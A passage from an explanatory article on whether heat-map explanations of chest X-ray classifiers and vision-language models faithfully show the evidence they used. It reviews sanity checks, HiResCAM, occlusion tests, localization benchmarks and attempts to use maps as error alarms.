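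Local performance figures are imprecise when they are based on few cases. If a hospital finds 10 cancers among 100 flagged masses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. With 100 cancers among 1,000 flagged masses, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%, but one hospital might need years to collect 1,000 masses on which its radiologists and the classifier disagree. The hospital must also follow up the women who did not have a biopsy, or it will miscount the cancers among them.

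Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a classifier gives many masses a probability p, then a share p of them should be cancers:

P(cancer | stated probability = p) = p

A classifier's probabilities can match the cancer rate across all masses and still mislead a radiologist who has already read a particular mass as benign. Suppose the classifier gives 200 masses a 30% probability of cancer, and 60 of them are cancers. Radiologists read 12 of these cancers and 108 of the 140 harmless masses as benign. The chance of cancer among these 120 masses is therefore 12 in 120, or 10%, which still exceeds the 2% threshold for a biopsy.

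If the radiologists' readings were equally accurate for masses that the classifier gave a 5% probability of cancer, about 1.3% of those they read as benign would be cancer. The radiologist could then still plan to repeat the mammogram in six months, without knowing why the classifier gave its score. However, radiologists may find these cancers harder to recognise, which would raise the figure. The hospital would have to measure the cancer rate among such disagreements between radiologist and classifier instead of calculating it from the overall figures.

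Software can warn about unusual images by comparing the averages of a new image's feature maps with those of the training images and checking whether the distance exceeds a cut-off the developer has chosen. If 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a department that reads 200 images a day will get about two false warnings daily. A justified warning still leaves the patient without a result from the classifier, as happened with the ungradable photographs in Thailand, so the hospital needs another way to read the image.

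Such a warning may not reveal a shortcut, because an image that contains one can look ordinary. For example, a chest X-ray with a drain would probably not trigger the warning if the training data contained many similar X-rays.

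## Does a heat map show what the classifier used?

The dispute over heat maps depends partly on whether a classifier's score came from the region the map marks. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease cannot settle this, because if the network relied on a chest drain, a faithful map should mark the drain. Researchers instead erase what the network has learned and check whether the map changes, retrain the network and check whether the map stays the same, or hide part of the image and check whether the score changes.

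### Erasing what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after that learning is removed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

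Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests, as did maps of the plain gradient for each pixel. Guided Backprop also maps individual pixels, but it ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its map of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random, and it resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that pixel map by Grad-CAM's, hardly changed either. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in their experiments with people, so the participants were judging a kind of picture that can look convincing without depending on the network.

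Some methods gave mixed results. One was integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. After randomization, its maps still showed the bird, but their values for and against the label were unrelated to the original ones. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed the change.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. A method passed if randomizing the network's weights changed a patient's map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray. This cut-off matters because smooth, coarse maps can look alike even when they highlight different areas. In Adebayo and colleagues' earlier test, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar after randomization, on one measure, as those of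 the two methods that failed.

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI, which scores whole regions | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

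Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that passed every time, and the maps that Chapagai and colleagues drew for chest X-rays in 2026 also passed a randomization test. So not all heat maps fail sanity checks. But Guided Backprop failed one team's test and passed the other's, although both teams used the same network design, Inception v3. The result evidently depends on the images or on how researchers decide whether two maps differ.

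Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can distort the test. In a photograph of one centred object, a good map for a trained network marks the object. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the object, because the image contains little else. The two maps can then agree even though the method works properly.

To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew which part of the picture determined the label. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it met the requirement that a map depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld accept this requirement but suspect it is too weak to separate good methods from bad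 ones. They did not test Grad-CAM. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that some effects depend on how the researchers draw the random weights.

Passing the test is therefore modest evidence that a heat map shows what the classifier used. It shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but a map could change with every adjustment to the weights and still mark the wrong part of the lung.

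### Training the network again

Arun and colleagues also trained Inception v3 twice on the same X-rays from different random starting points and compared the two networks' maps for each patient. They then compared Inception v3's maps with those of a DenseNet-121. They scored similarity from 0 (no shared structure) to 1 (identical maps), with 0.5 as the passing threshold. Grad-CAM failed both comparisons for pneumothorax and passed both for pneumonia.

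XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, with a similarity of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. But XRAI had also failed the randomization test on both sets of X-rays, so its maps may have been so repeatable partly because they depended so little on what each network had learned.

Another reason repeatability is a poor test of faithfulness is that two equally accurate networks can use different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Repeatability still matters to a hospital, because a software update could give the same patient a different heat map without changing the classifier's accuracy. Arun and colleagues found that all eight methods failed at least one test, and those tests included these comparisons between networks as well as tests of how well the maps located disease.

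### Where Grad-CAM misplaces evidence

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified a fault that the randomization test can miss. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, which is harmless only if every cell in the map has the same gradient. That is true of the pooled networks described earlier, which average each feature map and then apply one linear layer. Other networks skip the averaging and give each cell its own weight, so the same pattern can count for a disease in one place and against it in another.

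A toy network with one feature map and two regions shows the problem:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 4 | 2 |
| Weight in the last layer | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution to the class score | 8 | −2 |
| Average gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 1 |

The gradient in each region equals that region's weight, so Grad-CAM averages 2 and −1 to get 0.5. It multiplies both regions' values by 0.5, which makes region 2 half as bright as region 1. A clinician would take region 2 for supporting evidence, although it lowered the score from 8 to 6. If the weights were 1 and −2, the average would be −0.5 and both Grad-CAM values would be negative. The usual overlay would then be blank, even though region 1 added 4 to the disease score.

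Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ (∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j)

In the toy network this gives 8 and −2, the exact contributions. HiResCAM is provably exact for any network whose last feature maps feed directly into a single linear layer. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has such a guarantee for networks with several layers after the feature maps.

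In experiments on everyday photographs, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from two standard networks. They then showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method produced each one. For most kinds of object, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps therefore often looked more plausible, although they were less faithful.

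Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans on which HiResCAM marked the lungs for a lung finding while Grad-CAM marked the heart or the body wall. A clinician who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a prediction that the network had based on the correct organ. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the two maps disagree in this way.

The fault does not affect standard DenseNet-121 or ResNet models. Both pool their feature maps before the final layer, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heat map. A hospital can find out whether a product's heat maps could misplace evidence in this way by asking which layers come at the end of the network.

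### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some criticism of explanations rests on mathematics. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its share of the prediction. Their main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline:

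φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here f(x) is the model's output for the image, φⱼ is the number for feature j, and the baseline is often a black image or the training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

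The theorem concerns questions such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the score. For flexible enough models, including ordinary neural networks, no method that uses only such numbers is guaranteed to answer these questions better than random guessing.

A made-up case with one feature, the brightness of a marker on an X-ray, shows why. The baseline brightness is 0 and the marker's is 0.5. Between these values, one classifier's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another's rises from 0 to 1.4 at a brightness of 0.3, then falls to 1 at 0.5. Both scores end up 1 above their baseline values, so a complete method attributes 1 to the marker in both cases. Yet if these trends continued, making the marker slightly brighter would raise the first score and lower the second.

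The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, though this does not prove that Grad-CAM works. Grad-CAM assigns values to cells in a late layer rather than to input features, and those values do not have to add up to a difference from a baseline. The class activation map of a pooled network does add up to the score minus its constant term, but it also divides that total among cells rather than pixels.

The theorem also describes the worst case. To test real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained some on three sets of small images and checked whether five methods, including the plain gradient, could be used to predict if changing single pixels would affect the output. All five did about as well as guessing. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM, and clinicians care more about regions than single pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions and proposes scoring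 groups of features together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then testing it directly by changing the input many times and recording the model's output. In one example, a user wants to know whether the model is sensitive to ten pixels that contain a watermark. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect the sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

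### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is a less demanding way to test the model directly. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops, producing a map of which patches mattered.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used occlusion to check heat maps from vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. The usual heat map for such a model shows its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each image patch feeds into the next word. They divided each chest X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid (8 by 8 for one model), covered one patch at a time with grey, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They then calculated the rank correlation between this occlusion map and the attention map, which should be clearly positive if the attention map is faithful.

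| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The negative correlations are weak, and on a second collection of X-rays, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of about +0.05 to +0.06. The safest conclusion is that attention revealed almost nothing about which patches mattered. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation doesn't change this, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Qwen3-VL's maps are the most likely to mislead a radiologist, because they put nearly a fifth of the attention on the marked finding even though covering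 that area had little effect on the answer.

Other ways of drawing the map did not help. For the MedGemma models, maps from integrated gradients and two attention-based methods correlated negatively with the size of the occlusion effects (−0.18 to −0.28), and maps from two further methods had correlations close to zero. Covering patches with something other than grey did not produce a positive correlation either.

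Sadanandan and Behzadan included two conventional chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM to check that their tests could detect a working heat map. Both classifiers' maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than chance on every measure. The DenseNet's map also passed an insertion test, which restores an image's pixels in the order the map ranks them. The model's output recovered faster than with a random order, averaging 0.690 compared with 0.666.

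This evidence is encouraging for Grad-CAM but limited. The insertion result is statistically clear but small, and the outlines measure agreement with radiologists rather than what the classifier used. On hit rate, one of those measures of agreement, the best attention-based maps reached 51%, compared with 37.5% for one of the classifiers. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a correlation between the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps and an occlusion map, which would have been the direct comparison.

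Occlusion has its own weaknesses. A grey square is unlike anything in a normal X-ray, so the score may change because the image looks strange. If a patient has two patches of pneumonia and either is enough for a high score, covering one at a time may suggest that neither matters.

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed the first weakness with an image editor that replaces a finding with realistic healthy tissue. They kept a question only if the model had answered it correctly, removing the finding changed the answer, and editing the rest of the film did not. For one model, this left 2.3% of the questions. For the questions they kept, the researchers had good evidence that the model needed the marked region.

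Xiong and colleagues applied 11 methods to six vision-language models and measured the overlap between each map's box and the marked region, as a share of the total area they cover together. Grad-CAM's overlap was 34%, 9% and 20% on three collections of X-rays. Its boxes usually included most of the region but also much of the surrounding film. The researchers' own method, MedFocus, hides whole anatomical structures, such as the heart, and reports the one whose removal weakens the answer most. Its overlap was 54%, 15% and 33%, though it had some advantage on the first collection, which supplied its list of structures. Grad-CAM's poor results on vision-language models do not necessarily apply to a pooled classifier, for which the map has an exact relation to the score.

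### Answers that do not need the image

A heat map shows bright spots even when the model ignores the X-ray and the map has nothing to explain. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, which either shared the finding or did not.

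Two of the five vision-language models failed this test. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes did not follow the disease. The other three models used the image but still kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. A language model given only the question scored 55.3%, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small.

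The team also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image, compared with 3% to 10% when the black rectangle was in a corner. The marked region therefore mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. Blacking it out changed 6.3% of the correct answers from an image-only classifier that the team used as a reference. A yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure, since a score can fall a long way without crossing the cut-off. Even so, a heat map centred on the marked region could mislead a radiologist into thinking that the answer depended on it.

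### Written rationales

Vision-language models can also give written reasons for their answers, but these reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer, because the model generates them in the same way as any other text. Unlike a heat map, a sentence such as "the heart is enlarged" does name a finding that the radiologist can check.

Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier research on clinical image puzzles in which GPT-4V gave a flawed rationale for more than a third of its correct answers, most often because it had misread the image. This shows that a model can answer correctly and still give bad reasons. It does not show whether the model used those reasons, since a mistaken rationale can accurately describe how the model reached an answer that was right by luck.

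Xiong and colleagues tested more directly what their six models used. They prompted the models to reason step by step, then covered parts of the X-ray and measured how much less probable the original text became. In one example, the early words depended on the lungs in general, and the later, more specific words depended on the heart, which matched the diagnosis. Cases in which no anatomical structure seemed to matter were much rarer with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers.

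That second result may be partly due to how the measure is calculated. It adds up the drops in log probability over every word, so a long answer can cross the threshold through many tiny changes. A drop of 0.003 per word over 100 words adds up to 0.3, which lowers the probability of the whole text by 26%, just over the 25% that the team required. The same drop in a one-word answer would lower its probability by 0.3%.

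Even a rationale that depends on the right part of the X-ray may have no influence on the diagnosis that follows it. Researchers could test this by changing "the heart is enlarged" to "the heart is normal" in the model's rationale and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Lotfinia and colleagues report such a test.

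## Does a heat map mark the disease, and can it reveal a wrong prediction?

Even an unfaithful heat map could help a clinician if its bright spot reliably fell on the disease. Researchers test this by comparing heat maps with the regions that radiologists mark on the same images. But to help a clinician decide whether to trust a flag, a map must also look different when the classifier flags a healthy patient than when it flags a sick one.

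### How well heat maps match radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, built a benchmark that several later studies reuse. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, from an enlarged heart to pacemakers and other devices, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings separately, which showed how closely one expert's outline matches another's. The team called its collection of outlines CheXlocalize.

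They compared the outlines by hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the radiologist's outline. They also measured overlap, the area inside both outlines as a share of the total area they cover.

A heat map can overlap little with the outlined finding and still count as a hit. On one X-ray of a patient with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the hottest point was inside the outline. Radiologists also disagree about where a finding ends. Their average overlap was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.720.

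Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its hit rate was still 29% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its overlap was about a quarter lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, with a hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM beat the second group of radiologists on overlap for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung).

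These results were obtained under conditions that fairly favoured the maps. The team averaged 30 networks, which usually located findings better than a single network, and the main comparison left out findings that the classifier had missed. The radiologists also had an advantage, because they knew which finding to outline. The maps could still be wrong about the location of findings that the classifier detected well. For devices such as pacemakers, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but the map's hottest point was on the device in only 36% of cases.

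Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is the cause. Their maps had only 14 by 14 cells, and a small nodule can fit inside one. When a patient had several separate lesions, the map often showed one large patch covering all of them. The number of lesions had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's hit rate, but the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists widened as the number rose.

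This pattern makes heat maps less useful for the purpose their defenders have in mind. Radiologists rarely need help seeing an enlarged heart. They are more likely to overlook a small lesion, which the map is least likely to locate correctly.

When a heat map matches the diseased area poorly, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the network used the wrong evidence or the map misplaced the evidence. Saporta and colleagues concluded that heat maps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions.

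### What a box in the wrong place would score

A good match can mislead as well, because many findings tend to appear in the same part of the chest. A map could score well by marking the usual place without responding to anything particular in this patient's X-ray. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much this matters:

1. Keep the parts of the heat map above the midpoint of its range, and draw a box around the largest connected area.
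2. Count a success if the box overlaps the radiologist's box by at least 0.1.
3. Keep the size of the heat map's box but move it: a set distance away, to a random place, or to the centre of the image.
4. For each finding, compare the original box with whichever kind of moved box succeeds most often.

If the moved box does just as well, the position of the heat map added nothing for that finding.

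Qiu used 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around eight findings in the NIH archive. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's boxes succeeded 53% of the time, averaged over the findings, and the moved boxes succeeded 36% of the time. A box in the wrong place could therefore get about two-thirds of Grad-CAM's score. The overlap required for success was also low, and when Qiu raised it to 0.5, Grad-CAM succeeded for only 12% of the boxes.

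The problem is clearest for enlarged hearts. Qiu also scored the boxes by a second measure, which counts a success if at least a tenth of the predicted box lies inside the radiologist's. By that measure, a fixed box as large as the class activation map's succeeded for every enlarged heart. The heart is always near the middle of the film, and an enlarged one takes up much of it, so a large box placed there will almost always succeed. A heat map that marks the heart in one patient would therefore be about right for almost any other patient with this condition.

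Qiu therefore excluded the enlarged heart and counted how many of the other seven findings Grad-CAM located significantly better than the moved box. The count ranged from two to four across three networks and both measures. The true number may be somewhat higher, because comparing Grad-CAM with the best of three moved boxes makes the test strict. Grad-CAM can also carry a real signal when its success rate is low. It found only 13% of lung nodules, but in each of three training runs, its box did better than the moved box on 7 to 10 nodules and worse on none.

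On the CheXlocalize outlines, Grad-CAM beat the moved box on two of eight findings by one measure and three of ten by the other. Its average success rate by the first measure was 59.8%, slightly below the moved box's 60.6%. Radiologists passed the same test more often. When Qiu used one group's outlines as the prediction and the other group's as the answer, the predicted outlines beat their own moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested.

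That range is wide because the test is sensitive to box size. One group of radiologists typically drew outlines about two-thirds as large as the other's. A small box that moves away is more likely to miss altogether, so it is easier to beat. In the most favourable comparison, the group with tighter outlines won on seven of eight findings, and swapping the groups' roles reduced this to four. The comparison also left out cases the groups disagreed about, because it used only findings that both had marked. Radiologists probably do locate disease better than Grad-CAM, but the size of their lead on this test is uncertain.

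Another of Qiu's experiments shows that locating disease well is little evidence that a map explains the classifier. Qiu made a map without using the classifier or any disease labels, by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and marking what was unusual. This map located disease successfully 50% of the time, close to Grad-CAM's 53%. Multiplying it by the class activation map raised the figure to 60%, although the gain disappeared under two other ways of drawing the box. The combined map explained predictions less well than Grad-CAM, as its correlation with the results of hiding parts of the image was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for Grad-CAM.

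Vision-language models did worse on a similar test. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of MedGemma's attention fell inside the radiologist's box and inside boxes placed elsewhere. In 637 cases, 3.7% of the attention fell inside the radiologist's box, less than in a shifted box (4.2%) or in two kinds of random box (4.8% and 5.2%).

### When radiologists prefer the map with less overlap

*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an audit of four vision-language models that was accepted for the 2026 MICCAI medical imaging conference. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the models' heat maps with radiologists' markings, using three public collections of chest X-rays and an additional sample of patients with pneumothorax. In typical cases, the maps were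 no more accurate than simple templates that marked where a disease appears on average. There was evidence that two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, were locating the finding on the particular image, but only in unusual cases where it was far from its average position. This agrees with Qiu's result for an enlarged heart and suggests that tests should include many patients whose disease is in an unexpected place.

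Two radiologists also rated the maps in a reader study of 124 cases. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped more with the marked regions, but The New Indian Express reports that the radiologists rated MedGemma's more highly. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful because a radiologist often needs to examine the tissue around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. If so, overlap is a poor guide to which map a hospital should display. But the ratings measure how useful a map seems, and a broad patch over the usual area could seem useful without helping anyone reach the right diagnosis.

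The maps also became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said the models may make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the heat map. That would be a serious weakness in a warning system, because a model that wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax would mark the place where pneumothorax usually appears, and the mistake would look like a correct result.

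Some maps are easy to recognise as misplaced. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention maps from a model that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. They judged 54.3% acceptably placed. Another 26.7% missed the disease completely, mostly because the bright area was on a pacemaker lead or other device.

### Testing the map as an error alarm

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' outlines tended to rise with the classifier's confidence. They suggested that heat maps might be safer to use when the classifier is confident that a disease is present. However, their analysis included false alarms, which have no outlined disease to overlap with, so part of the correlation may arise because confident predictions were more often correct.

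To examine errors directly, Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH archive, then tested both on other NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam. Each model made a yes-or-no decision about up to 12 findings on every film, or 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors that a reliable warning could have caught.

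The maps often missed the disease. For 520 findings on the Stanford X-rays, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who picked a single point were inside it 88.8% of the time. DenseNet-121's hit rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts on X-rays from the NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining on X-rays from Hanoi.

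A hospital cannot use the hit rate to detect errors in new patients, because nobody has outlined their disease yet. Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure that software could calculate from the X-ray and the heat map alone. They chose what they call anatomical enrichment, which measures how far the map is concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the heat map's total brightness inside the chest region / share of the image that the chest region covers

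The chest region includes the lungs, the heart and a small margin around them. If it covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat map's brightness, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently. If the chest filled 80% of the image, the same 80% of the brightness would give an E of 1, so the map would not be concentrated on the chest.

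Before running the analysis, the team wrote down three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital | Supported for 5 of 6 findings at Stanford and 4 of 10 in Hanoi | Not supported; some became more concentrated |
| Correct flags have more chest-centred maps than wrong flags | Supported only in Hanoi | Supported only at the NIH, and weakly |
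| Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves error detection at new hospitals | Not supported | Not supported |

The heat maps did respond to the change of hospital, then, but that did not make them useful for finding the wrong flags.

For the last hypothesis, the team measured confidence mainly by the margin, the distance between the class score and the cut-off for a flag. If the cut-off is −0.85 (a probability of 30%) and the score is 0.4 (60%), the margin is 1.25. They combined the margin with how much the probability changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted this combination on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without, and tested both versions on the remaining NIH patients and at the other sites.

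The results are AUCs, but here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless alarm scores 0.5. These are the figures for DenseNet-121's flags:

| Site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Margin and mirror check | Margin, mirror check and enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
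| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |

Adding the map barely changed the AUC at the NIH and reduced it in Hanoi. For the transformer, every change was smaller than 0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for both models at every site, which means that among 100 random pairs of one correct and one wrong flag, adding the map would put at most about one more pair in the right order.

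Confidence was only a modest guide itself, but it worked to a similar degree at every site.

### The flags from Hanoi

The Hanoi figures, the most favourable to heat maps, show what the AUCs would mean in practice. DenseNet-121 raised 1,160 flags there, 504 correct and 656 wrong. Suppose the hospital has time to follow up only half of them, and can choose those 580 by the model's confidence, by how chest-centred the map is, or at random.

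| How the hospital chooses 580 flags | Wrong flags kept | Correct flags kept | Correct flags set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | About 244 | About 336 | About 168 |
| Most chest-centred map | About 292 | About 288 | About 216 |
| At random | 328 | 252 | 252 |

Compared with a random choice, choosing by the heat map avoids 36 wrong flags, while choosing by confidence avoids 84 without needing a heat map. Neither method is good enough to replace a radiologist's judgement, since 42% of the most confident flags were still wrong and a third of the correct flags were in the half set aside.

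A developer who looked only at these X-rays might conclude that a chest-centred map is mild evidence that a flag is correct. But at the NIH, keeping only the half of the flags with the most chest-centred maps would have slightly raised the share that were wrong, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

This reversal explains why the combined alarm got worse in Hanoi. When the team fitted it on NIH patients, a concentrated map was a slight sign of error once confidence was taken into account, so the formula gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, a concentrated map was a sign that the flag was correct, and the formula pushed the ranking in the wrong direction. Two other explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, moved the same way between the NIH and Hanoi, so the cause is not peculiar to Grad-CAM. (LIME hides groups of pixels at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score.)

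Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings at each site. Maps for an enlarged heart are more concentrated on the chest than maps for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. At the NIH, the median values of E were 1.94 and 1.44. Now imagine two hospitals where the classifier flags 100 enlarged hearts and 100 infiltrations:

| | Wrong heart flags (of 100) | Wrong infiltration flags (of 100) | What a chest-centred map seems to indicate |
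|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60 | 40 | An error |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 | A correct flag |

The map does not distinguish a correct heart flag from a wrong one in either hospital. It only shows which finding the classifier flagged, which the radiologist can already read on the screen. In the real data, too, enrichment within single findings barely distinguished correct flags from wrong ones, with a median AUC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

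Differences in labeling may also have contributed. Software, which is error-prone, extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably real disease. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not know the direction of the relationship in advance. When the team refitted the formula on the Hanoi X-rays, enrichment received a positive weight, but the improvement in detecting wrong flags was too small to distinguish from zero.

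### Why a confident mistake has a plausible map

A classifier can make a wrong prediction even when it relies on the right part of the image. The network is trained to respond to patterns in the chest, and a healthy chest can contain something that resembles disease, such as an old scar that looks like pneumonia.

The earlier toy pneumonia classifier produced a class activation map with the values 6, 0, −1 and −1, which gave a probability of 77%. Suppose one patient has pneumonia in the top left of the film and another has a scar there, and the network's white-patch feature map has the value 4 for both. Both patients get the same score and the same heat map. A whiter scar would raise both the probability of pneumonia and the top-left value of the class activation map, so the map would show stronger evidence in a believable place as the prediction became more confidently wrong.

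The score fixes the total of the class activation map but not where the evidence lies, so enrichment could in principle have added information. For flagged findings, it was almost unrelated to the margin. But enrichment did not separate wrong flags from correct ones, because both had their evidence in the chest about as often. For DenseNet-121, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct and wrong flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of the maps were less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. A radiologist who relied on the map highlighting an area outside the chest, such as a shoulder, would therefore rarely be warned of a wrong flag.

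### Missed disease and the limits of the test

A classifier also makes a mistake when it fails to flag a disease. DenseNet-121's maps did contain a signal of these errors, because the evidence for a missed finding was more concentrated on the chest than the evidence for a finding that was truly absent, as one would expect when a score falls just short of the cut-off. The margin already captured most of this signal. After refitting with local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. These are the best results for heat maps in the study, but a clinician would benefit only if the software also checked the maps for findings it had not flagged.

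Chapagai and colleagues would rather use local labels to reset the cut-offs. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, DenseNet-121 detected only one of 121 cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford. It still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, so a lower cut-off would have detected many of the missed cases.

The study tested only one, crude summary of each map. On average, 99% of the area of the Stanford outlines lies inside the chest region, but so does most of what a map could mark by mistake. A map centred on the healthy lung could get the same E as one centred on the diseased lung, and a pacemaker lead over the heart would count as chest. Other summaries might do better. Chapagai and colleagues mention disagreement between explanation methods, which was large in their data. Some figures are also less certain than others, because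 the comparison of halves in Hanoi was one of several analyses that the team added after the planned ones, and Stanford had only 16 cases of pneumothorax.

A radiologist can look at the film under the bright spot and recognise a skin fold or a scar, which enrichment cannot do. Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists use the maps, so their results are evidence against an automatic alarm based on where the map is bright, but they don't show how many of the 656 wrong flags in Hanoi a radiologist would have caught.

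## Do interpretable classifiers lose accuracy, and do their explanations mean what they seem to?

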